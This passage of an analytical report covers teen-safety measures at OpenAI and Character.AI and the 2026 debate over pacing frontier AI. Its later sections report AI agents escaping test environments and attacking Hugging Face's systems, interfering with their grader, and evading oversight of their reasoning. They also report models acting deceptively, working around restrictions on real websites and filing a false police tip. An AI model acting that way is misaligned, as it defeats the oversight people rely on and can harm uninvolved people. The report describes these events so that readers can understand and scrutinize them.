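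OpenAI promised parental controls in the same post and introduced them a month later. A parent who links an account to a teenager's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, turn off features such as voice and memory, and receive an alert if OpenAI detects signs of serious danger. The teenager can end the link, but the parent is notified, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens*. These controls do nothing for a teenager whose parents never set them up. Experience with social media suggests that most families won't, as the Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* points out.

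OpenAI had also announced a separate experience for under-18s in September 2025. Josh Golin, who directs the children's advocacy group Fairplay (2025), immediately objected that "just labeling something a teen version does not make it safe for teens". To identify which users should get the teen version, OpenAI began estimating ages in January 2026 with a program that uses what people talk about, when they are active, how old their account is and what age they gave. Adults whom the program mistakes for teenagers can prove their age through an outside company.

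Adults got new protections too. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a feature that lets them name a friend or relative whom the company may notify in a crisis. OpenAI also reported that its safety summaries improved safe responses by 39 percent in its tests on suicide and self-harm.

OpenAI released ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026, eleven months after first announcing an under-18 version. It is a set of features and restrictions that ChatGPT applies to accounts that appear to belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. They include a sensitive-content filter that teenagers cannot turn off, reminders to take breaks, and a Study mode that gives hints instead of answers. OpenAI said the chatbot should not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

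OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens before it was finished. Parental alerts about eating disorders, one of the advertised additions, did not start until 10 September. *ChatGPT for Teens Is an Immediate, Dismal Failure* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that a Business Insider reporter posing as a 15-year-old got ChatGPT to write a school essay after very little persuasion. OpenAI responded that the feature was "just rolling out today". Gradual rollouts are normal for web products, but parents who read the announcement could reasonably have believed that the protections were already working.

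### Common Sense Media's tests

Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, tested ChatGPT shortly before the August launch. Its Youth AI Safety Institute then reran the same prompts on teen accounts with the new features. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports the results from more than 4,000 prompts, about half from each period.

Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a particular kind of professional or a more general medical service. Testers then checked what ChatGPT offered.

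| ChatGPT's reply to the 201 prompts | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Gave any crisis resource | 77% | 74% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |
| Encouraged talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

Chance alone would typically produce a gap of about four percentage points between two sets of 201 replies, so the three-point fall in crisis resources could easily be chance, but the ten-point fall in hotlines probably isn't. OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between the two periods, as the institute acknowledges, so the comparison can't show that the teen features made ChatGPT worse. The finding that ChatGPT offered no resource in about a quarter of these cases is more secure because it doesn't depend on the comparison.

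ChatGPT's replies were often good. It refused to help a supposed 13-year-old hide an eating disorder from her mother and urged her to see a doctor. It also refused explicit sexual role-play. But it had almost stopped asking the follow-up questions a clinician would use to check whether someone was in immediate danger. When a tester described symptoms of psychosis and then claimed to have been joking, ChatGPT agreed to delete what the tester had disclosed from its memory.

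OpenAI also kept asking for feedback in the teen version. When one tester played a teenager who had not slept for four days and was hearing voices, the app interrupted to ask them to choose between two replies. An hour into another tester's conversation about disordered eating, it asked them to rate the app. OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on choices like these, and it still trains on teenagers' conversations unless they or their parents opt out.

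The harshest finding was that parents received no alerts when testers used new teen accounts to talk openly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour. Testers had linked more than a dozen of these accounts to parent accounts. Two accounts that testers had used for weeks produced two alerts each, and the institute inferred that alerts depend on a history of worrying conversations. That is plausible, but four alerts are very little evidence.

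OpenAI called the findings inaccurate, saying that much of the alert testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). The institute replied that some accounts had been linked for longer than the three hours OpenAI specified, but it did not say how many, which affects how strong the evidence is. If the system caught half of such conversations, six properly linked accounts would all fail to produce an alert less than 2 percent of the time, but a single account would fail half the time. OpenAI added the waiting period to its help page only after the institute had sent it the draft report, so a parent would not have known about it beforehand.

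OpenAI's reply about age estimation is stronger. Testers registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds, then talked about middle school and said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the stated age but did not turn on the teen version during seven days of testing. OpenAI told Fried that its system can take up to two weeks and adds some protections in the meantime. The test was too short to show that the system never works, but a 13-year-old in trouble may need the full protections sooner than that.

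OpenAI said its own, larger dataset showed that ChatGPT was displaying crisis hotlines to minors more often. That increase alone does not answer the criticism, because ChatGPT could display hotlines more often and still miss the people who need help most. In the institute's tests, ChatGPT gave a crisis resource in response to 27 of 30 questions about attention deficit disorder that did not call for one. OpenAI could resolve the question by publishing how often ChatGPT misses serious cases.

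The disagreement is partly about what the features are for. A teenager can delete one word from a message to leave a study session that a parent has scheduled. OpenAI confirmed that this was intentional, because it wanted a flexible tool instead of a lock. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media said that parents would not notice how little had changed (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*).

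Common Sense Media campaigns for stricter rules, but OpenAI helps fund it, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). The two have also backed a California child-safety measure together. Common Sense Media asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until the protections work. That would help only if OpenAI could identify teenagers. Otherwise, many would claim to be adults and get a version with fewer safeguards.

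### What OpenAI said in court

In the Raine case, by contrast, OpenAI told the court in November 2025 that the death resulted from Raine's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT (Lawler, 2025, *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT*). It cited terms of use that bar minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and anyone from using it for self-harm.

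The word "unforeseeable" is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's public statements. In August the company had said it had been training its models since early 2023 not to give self-harm instructions, and that their safeguards could fail in long conversations, so it clearly foresaw that suicidal people would use ChatGPT. The argument about consent also poorly describes how the product works, because the Youth AI Safety Institute found that even in 2026 OpenAI did not check whether a parent had agreed.

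But lawyers have good reasons to write this way. A defendant that leaves a defense out of its first answer may lose the right to use it later, so lawyers usually list every defense that might apply, even if some are hard to reconcile. The "and/or" in OpenAI's sentence is typical of such lists. In American product law, a company can often avoid liability for misuse only if it could not reasonably have foreseen that misuse, so a lawyer would want the word "unforeseeable" there.

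Admitting fault can also be expensive. California's rules of evidence generally protect expressions of sympathy after an accident, but not accompanying statements of fault. A company can therefore call a death heartbreaking with little legal risk, but if it says its product caused the death, that statement could become evidence in dozens of other suits. Insurers may object to such admissions too.

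OpenAI's denial of liability is weak evidence about its sincerity, because a company would probably deny liability whether or not it sincerely regretted Raine's death. But its lawyers could have disputed that ChatGPT caused the death without also accusing a 16-year-old of breaking the terms of use. By the same reasoning, the August explanation deserves more credit than an expression of sympathy, because it contained a sentence the families could quote against OpenAI.

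### Character.AI's ban and settlements

Character.AI went further than OpenAI in restricting its product. On 29 October 2025 it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November and would be limited to two hours of it a day until then. It promised them other features, such as making videos and stories with the characters. It also introduced age checks that combine its own software with outside verification services.

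Character.AI said that regulators, safety experts and parents had raised questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers even when its content filters worked perfectly. Most safety measures are based on the assumption that a chatbot is acceptable once it stops saying certain things, but Character.AI accepted that the conversation itself might be the problem. The company apologized to its young users for removing open-ended chat, but did not say that its product had harmed anyone.

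That same month, the company was still disputing liability for Sewell Setzer's death (UnHerd, 2025). It settled with his mother and four other families in January. The families avoided years of litigation and a trial about their children's private messages. Other parents and researchers lost the chance to see internal documents that a trial might have made public. Because the terms are secret, it is impossible to tell whether the payments were large enough to be a deterrent.

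The ban was a costly step for a company that depends on people talking to its characters, even though minors were a small share of its users by stated age. But like OpenAI's teen version, it protects only minors whom the age checks identify.

### The Tumbler Ridge apology

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at a school, before killing herself, DW reported. In June 2025 OpenAI had flagged her ChatGPT account over conversations describing gun violence. About a dozen employees debated whether to tell the police and decided against it, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town OpenAI failed to alert police* (2026). OpenAI concluded that the account did not show an imminent threat, but banned it. After the shooting, the company contacted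 the Canadian police.

In a letter to Tumbler Ridge dated 23 April, Altman wrote, "I am deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement to the account" (Newsday). He said that he, the mayor and David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, had agreed to give the community time to grieve before a public apology (AM 920 The Answer's *Altman apologizes after OpenAI failed to alert police before Tumbler Ridge killings*). Eby called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

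The letter is unusually specific for a corporate apology, since Altman named the decision he regretted. OpenAI also said it was making its criteria for contacting the police more flexible, according to *OpenAI CEO apologizes to Tumbler Ridge community*. Under the policy it published in August 2025, it would consider calling the police only over an "imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". The shooting came eight months after the ban, so a rule that required an imminent threat was poorly suited to this case.

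A looser reporting rule has drawbacks too. Suppose 10,000 users a year describe violence in ways that worry OpenAI's reviewers, and five of those users would go on to attack someone. If the company reported all 10,000, the police would get 2,000 reports for every real attacker, and many of the others would be novelists, gamers or people venting. Some would be in a mental-health crisis, which a visit from armed officers can make worse. The June decision was therefore not obviously careless at the time. Nobody knows what the police would have done with a report, though Eby said it looked as though OpenAI could have prevented the shooting.

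### Enough people to read the warnings

Many of these measures depend on human reviewers. In its August 2025 post, OpenAI said "a small team" handled threats to others. The Pulitzer Center investigation into the company's reviewers describes a tiny group facing millions of messages. One reviewer, Sarah, felt as though she read people's diaries for a living.

OpenAI could not have people read everything. It estimated that 1.2 million users a week showed possible signs of suicidal planning. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each, the work would take 100,000 hours a week, or 2,500 people working full time. If software first selected the most worrying 1 percent, 25 people could do it, though covering nights and weekends would take more. A small team may therefore be enough, but the smaller it is, the more the software has to screen out and the more people in danger it is likely to miss.

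The Pulitzer Center's finding that the reviewers could not keep up is therefore more damaging than the size of the team, because it suggests that OpenAI had not hired enough people to review even the messages left after the software had narrowed them down. Golin raised the same concern in Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, asking how many chats OpenAI reviews each day, how many people review them and how long they spend on each.

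OpenAI's parental alerts show some signs of improvement. When Common Sense Media tested them in November 2025, they took at least 24 hours to arrive. The two alerts that arrived after the August 2026 launch came within an hour, which is OpenAI's target. Two alerts are too few to show that the system is reliable, and their speed doesn't indicate how many cases it misses. OpenAI can afford to hire more reviewers, so a backlog would reflect its priorities more than technical difficulty.

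### Warnings, exposure and change

Critics often infer a company's motives from when it acts. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), a group that campaigns for tougher technology laws, responded to OpenAI's plan for parental controls by arguing that Altman and Zuckerberg have the tools to prevent harm but "lack the will". The dates of five cases give this argument some support.

| Harm | First known warning | Public exposure | Acknowledgement | Change |
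|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's failures with people in distress | March 2025 | August 2025 | August 2025 | Parental controls, September 2025 |
| Teenagers' attachment to Character.AI | 2023, about chatbots in general | October 2024 | October 2025, as a possible risk | Ban on open-ended chat, November 2025 |
| Meta chatbots' romantic talk with minors | Early 2024 | August 2025 | August 2025 | New rules, August 2025 |
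| Grok's sexualized images | 2025 | January 2026 | January 2026, in part | Limits on images, January 2026 |
| Tumbler Ridge | June 2025 | February 2026 | April 2026 | Looser criteria for calling police, 2026 |

In all five cases, someone had raised a concern months or years before the public heard about the harm. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the March 2025 warning about ChatGPT came from OpenAI's own study of heavy users, and that its executives were receiving emails from users that same month about strange, revelatory conversations. Internal warnings alone had not been enough in these cases, but within weeks of the publicity, Meta and xAI made changes they could have made earlier.

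The dates can't show why the companies acted. Publicity puts pressure on a company, but it also gives staff information, such as a full transcript they had never seen. Some changes were already under way. OpenAI wrote on the day of the Raine suit that it had planned to publish more about users in distress after its next major update, and ChatGPT was already suggesting breaks in very long sessions. The suit may have brought the announcement forward without prompting the work. Character.AI's ban came 13 months after the first suit, so publicity does not always produce a quick response.

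The table also includes only harms that became public. A company that quietly acted on 190 of 200 serious warnings a year would still look constantly neglectful, because outsiders would mostly hear about the other ten. Its public cases could look much like those of a company that ignored all 200 until a journalist called. Internal records of which warnings led to changes would help distinguish the two. The families suing OpenAI may obtain some of those records if their cases continue, but a settlement could keep them private.

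## The September 2026 calls to slow down and what followed

For years AI companies responded to public criticism by changing one product at a time. In September 2026 the heads of the largest companies said that AI itself was advancing too fast. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had each lost control of AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own.

### The Hugging Face break-in and Astra

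In mid-July Hugging Face, which hosts other developers' models and data, reported that an autonomous agent had attacked its systems, but it did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI investigated and announced on 21 July that the agent was its own, as Cameron (2026) reported in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*. The agent had escaped from a closed environment during a security test. OpenAI promised more protections and closer monitoring of its internal tests.

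About a week later Anthropic announced that its models had also left test environments and entered real computer systems. Both companies paused some evaluations while they added safeguards, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). The Hugging Face break-in did little economic damage, but the victim noticed it before the developer did, and fixing faults later depends on noticing them quickly. *Ten days that changed the course of AI* (Bensinger and Seetharaman, 2026) reported that in most of the cases the two companies had disclosed by mid-September, the agents had acted months earlier without the companies' knowledge.

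OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, after slowing its release in August for more safety testing. It was the first model OpenAI had rated "Critical" for cyberattacks, the highest level in its framework. OpenAI limited the strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers and promised paying customers the rest within days. Its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*).

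OpenAI also acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor. Models of this kind write out their reasoning as they work, and developers search that text for signs of deception. The problem appeared in tests of whether Astra could evade oversight. OpenAI called the decline in its ability to monitor the model serious, though it thought Astra still struggled to hide the reasoning it needed for complex tasks. It did not delay the model again over this.

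Three days later OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay on what he called "intellect we don't fully understand" (Pachocki, *An Alien Mind*, 2026). He asked for stronger safeguards and international coordination. According to a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, also titled *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki expects recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, within a few years. He also wrote that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own if it had to, but that one company could not solve the problem alone.

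### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and said he was leaving the industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". (Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people.) His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

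Coxon, who had worked at two of the competing companies, considered the companies' safety work too weak for the pressure it was under, though he did not dismiss it as fake (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He said that researchers who see the dangers carry on because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop, which is the logic of a race to the bottom.

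The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent, but this was a personal opinion, and nobody has the data to calculate such a figure. He also wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". That statement is better evidence than his estimate because he was describing the state of work that he runs.

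### Nine hours on 12 September

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). An hour later Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Musk had signed the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, but he founded xAI the same year. Sam Altman agreed that afternoon that "we need to pace the frontier". That evening Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, wrote that the details needed work but "the direction is correct".

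Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reconstructed the day's events and pointed out that the companies had yet to agree on what "slow" meant. Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed slowing down in their replies but did not commit anyone to a particular pace.

### Amodei's case for pacing

Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies should take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and that outside evaluators should confirm that they have. He does not want companies to stop training models. He gave two reasons for pacing to start now.

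The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new generation takes 12 months to develop and that each one speeds up work on the next by a quarter. The next four generations then take 9.6, 7.7, 6.1 and 4.9 months. If researchers need six months to find and fix each new model's faults, the fifth generation replaces the fourth before they have finished. Joe Benton, another researcher who had recently left Anthropic, told Bensinger and Seetharaman that at such a pace "you can't see the problems fast enough to fix them".

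His second reason was the Hugging Face incident, in which a group of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to interfere with the system that graded them. Amodei feared that in six to twelve months a more capable but equally misaligned group could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gave no calculation for this timeframe. Because similar but milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, he urged every leading company to act as though it had caused the Hugging Face incident itself.

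Amodei also explained that a pause had made little sense to him in 2023 because it was unclear what anyone would do with the extra time. The models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so in his view studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from current models about what can go wrong. He thinks an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk.

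This argument is reasonable for the loss of control over powerful AI, but it applies less well to the harms that ordinary users have suffered. In 2023, companies could have tested long conversations with distressed people without waiting for more capable models.

His plan has three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives outside assessors lasting, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
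- **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

The second step needs government help because rivals who agree to slow down may break competition law. The third step's main difficulty is verification.

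### The objection about China

President Trump called the alarm about AI a "hoax" and said that a slowdown would benefit only China. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) wrote that Trump's instincts were right. David Sacks, a former Trump official, also warned that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up. He challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, he would see the proposal as an attempt at regulatory capture or an election trick.

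Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips that AI developers use, had objected to Amodei's approach well before the essay. At a Paris technology conference in June 2025, he told reporters he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said. Huang argued that companies should develop AI in the open if they want it to be safe, rather than develop it in private and then tell others it is safe. Anthropic denied that Amodei had ever claimed only his company could build safe AI. A slowdown would reduce Nvidia's sales, but Huang's argument for openness also supports outside evaluation.

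Amodei accepted part of the objection about China. He wrote that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead, because beyond that Chinese projects would pull ahead and threaten national security. If the lead is eight months, for example, and American companies drop to half speed while Chinese companies keep theirs, the lead disappears after 16 months. By then, American companies are eight months behind where they would have been at full speed. A gentler slowdown would use up the lead later, but the total delay still could not exceed eight months.

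The best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones, so coordination among democracies would probably not provide the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes for. The real lead may be longer, because the leading American companies also have stronger models that they have not released. Chinese developers who learn from American models would also slow down if American companies did. If these two factors do not add enough time, the plan needs an agreement with China or measures that lengthen the lead, such as the export controls Amodei supports. Chinese state media accused him of using Cold War tactics to preserve American dominance.

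In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he thinks the danger of a Chinese lead has been asserted more than demonstrated. He asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh all of those, he argues, nobody should assume that the United States would still control it. A Chinese lead could still be harmful, but his questions show that the objection needs an estimate of how much a few months would matter, and neither Trump's posts nor Sacks's warning provides one.

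### Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic began the first step within five weeks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had started work with employee-like access. Anthropic gave the team's six members company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. It also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, but its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

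METR published its first results under this arrangement on 5 November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. METR's willingness to disagree publicly with the company hosting it shows that its role was more than nominal.

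METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company, which was Amodei's first reason for pacing. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a sensible reason for a company worried about a race, but the redactions prevent outsiders from checking the evidence for one of the essay's central claims. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they affected important findings, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

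Amodei had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because METR has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. He also thinks METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it assesses. METR acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of them. Gyges wrote a month before the evaluators started, and METR's disagreement over the threshold counts somewhat against his doubts about its independence. But he is right about authority, since METR can only publish what it finds or leave, whereas a bank supervisor has legal powers.

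In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute over sensitive information. In mid-November, it announced its own assessment agreements. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask assessors to delay publication. A delay could make a warning about a model much less useful by pushing it past the model's release.

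### Anthropic's October report

On 9 October, six days before announcing METR's access, Anthropic reported more incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). During tests and ordinary work inside the company, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

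In one case in July, the AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, but the site marked it as spam. Fortune and The Business Times reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". A believable tip could have sent detectives after an innocent person in that time.

Slower progress at the frontier would not have prevented this, because Haiku 4.5 is a small, cheap model that Anthropic had released in October 2025. The company needed a test environment without access to real websites, and someone to read the records of what its models did there. A slower pace could give staff more time for such work but does not guarantee that they will do it.

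### The accord, the hotline and the second essay

Anthropic and other companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The pledge committed the industry to some outside scrutiny, although the president had dismissed the alarm. But an external auditor may be a team that works in the company's offices or a firm that tests a finished model for a week. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, EconoTimes reported.

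Progress on global coordination has been modest. In September the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a hotline for reporting incidents. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). A hotline could stop one country from mistaking a runaway agent for an attack, but it does not limit how fast either country develops AI.

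Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, outlines legislation with five parts. Companies would have to assess their risks, undergo tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also cap how fast AI may improve itself, so that the process never becomes fully automatic, and control the overall pace of the most advanced models. It would bind the companies that had not volunteered and avoid the antitrust problem. Amodei still considers a full stop neither feasible nor desirable, unlike Senator Bernie Sanders, whose bill to ban superintelligence has not become law.

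The essay also defends Anthropic's strategy of racing while warning about the race, a strategy Amodei calls a "race to the top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies soon become interested in the practice. If so, careful companies gain a recruiting benefit that the simple game of early release leaves out. Amodei admits that the method works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

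In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, so he objects to letting the companies police themselves.

### The share sale and the shelved model

In an interview released on the day of the first essay, Altman told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public in 2026. He said the company had too much safety work to do and could do it better while private. Public shareholders might well have pressed for faster growth. But the promise covered less than four months, and Altman did not rule out going public in 2027. Anthropic kept preparing to go public.

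OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorized. Amodei had warned about these kinds of faults, and this time OpenAI found them before the release. The company released another version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited at most two months longer for a new Astra model than OpenAI had planned.

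### Releases after the pledge

Google DeepMind also released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, ranked it third overall, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Judging only by the number of releases, one might conclude that the September statements had changed nothing.

A release can be a large advance, a cheaper version of an existing product or a small repair. As a coding agent, Neon scored about as well as Claude Fable 5.2 at roughly half the cost per task, which helps customers but does not extend what AI can do. Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google had opened to selected users three weeks earlier, scored nine points higher on Artificial Analysis's index than its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon. Four releases that each added one point would raise the release count more than Carbon did but would be a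 smaller advance.

Counting releases can also make progress look slower than it is. A company may keep its strongest model private and use it to build the next one. It would then release models less often while its research sped up, and the public would lose the gradual experience with new systems that OpenAI's case for iterative deployment relies on.

To tell whether a company is pacing itself, outsiders would need to know how fast its best internal models are improving and how fast they would have improved without the pledge. The companies would have to agree on how to measure the actual rate, and the rate without the pledge can only be estimated.

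### The dispute over perplexity

On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reported that the two men would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. They suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea that came from Pachocki.

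Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Testers show the model a passage one word (or piece of a word) at a time and record the probability it gave each actual next word. They multiply these probabilities, take the nth root, where n is the number of words, and divide 1 by the result. If a model gives four successive words probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the product is 1/64, its fourth root is about 0.354, and the perplexity is about 2.8. This is the same uncertainty as a choice among 2.8 equally likely words each time. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

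This number has advantages for an agreement. It takes little compute to calculate, it changes smoothly as training proceeds, and nobody has to judge whether an answer is good. Developers can also measure it before a model is finished, whereas tests of finished products come too late to slow development.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit on it would push them toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. A model can become much better at repairing software that way without becoming any better at predicting ordinary text, so a company at the perplexity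 limit could keep making its models more capable.

Research from 2022 supports Kaplan's first point. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that even small language models predicted the next word better than people did. Those models were far less capable than people at almost everything else, so comparing a model's perplexity with a human's is a poor way to tell when AI exceeds human ability in the ways that matter for safety.

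Limits on computing power, the obvious alternative, would also restrain companies less and less if they stayed fixed, because better algorithms need less computation to reach the same result. Kaplan wrote that such algorithms have driven most recent progress. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and California's law on frontier models applies only above that number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year.

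A combination of measures, such as perplexity, performance on long tasks and the speed of AI research inside each company, would be harder to game than a single measure. Some of these figures are commercial secrets like those Anthropic removed from METR's report, so the companies might have to show them to evaluators instead of to one another.

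## The dispute over motive

Amodei wrote in September that Anthropic's warnings had led people to accuse it of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture. These accusations are older than his essay, and they describe quite different schemes. A company that uses danger as advertising wants to impress people. A company that hopes to burden its rivals wants a new law, while a company that hopes to be left alone by looking responsible would prefer no law, or a mild one.

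### Danger as advertising

In 2021 Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that depends on and feeds the hype it attacks. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on AI products that cannot do what their makers promise, gives an example. Senator Jeff Merkley worried that governments could use emotion-recognition software to pick out dissidents in public places with great accuracy. He meant to criticize the software, but he accepted the sellers' claim that it can read emotions.

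Vinsel was mainly complaining about other critics. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarizes a 2024 essay in which he faulted scholars for studying the latest hyped technology instead of things that already hurt people. He had grouped Altman's promises with the 2023 letter asking for a pause in an earlier article, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Don’t Get Distracted by the Hype Around Generative AI*. He thought both promoted "feverish visions of the future" that had little to do with what the tools could reliably do.

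Other writers have applied the idea to the companies' own warnings. GPT-4's system card described the model persuading a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, but left out how much people had prompted and helped it. Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) suggests that companies volunteer such stories because they are "the best advertising money can't buy".

The computer scientist Cal Newport calls the practice "doom trolling". In *Dear AI Companies*, published in June 2026, he imagined Ford publishing a glossy report warning that its pickup trucks might burst into flames and that it could do nothing while less cautious carmakers existed. The comparison leaves out why frightening stories might sell AI. A truck is worth less if it might catch fire, but an AI system that could take over the internet would presumably also be very good at ordinary work, so an investor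 might pay more for a share in the company that built it.

In August, the investor Gavin Baker complained that Amodei's warnings were turning people against AI and feeding opposition to data centers (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). If Baker is right, the warnings are bad advertising to almost everyone except investors. Amodei denied that the warnings were the main cause, replying that the problem is "fundamentally a crisis of trust" and that the companies have not yet delivered the benefits they promised (Willison, 2026).

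A warning can be good publicity and still be true. When Vinsel wrote in 2023, chatbots mostly produced text, and he could fairly call the fears remote. By July 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems. The fact that a warning helps a company raise money is weak evidence about whether its executives believe it.

### Future disasters and present harm

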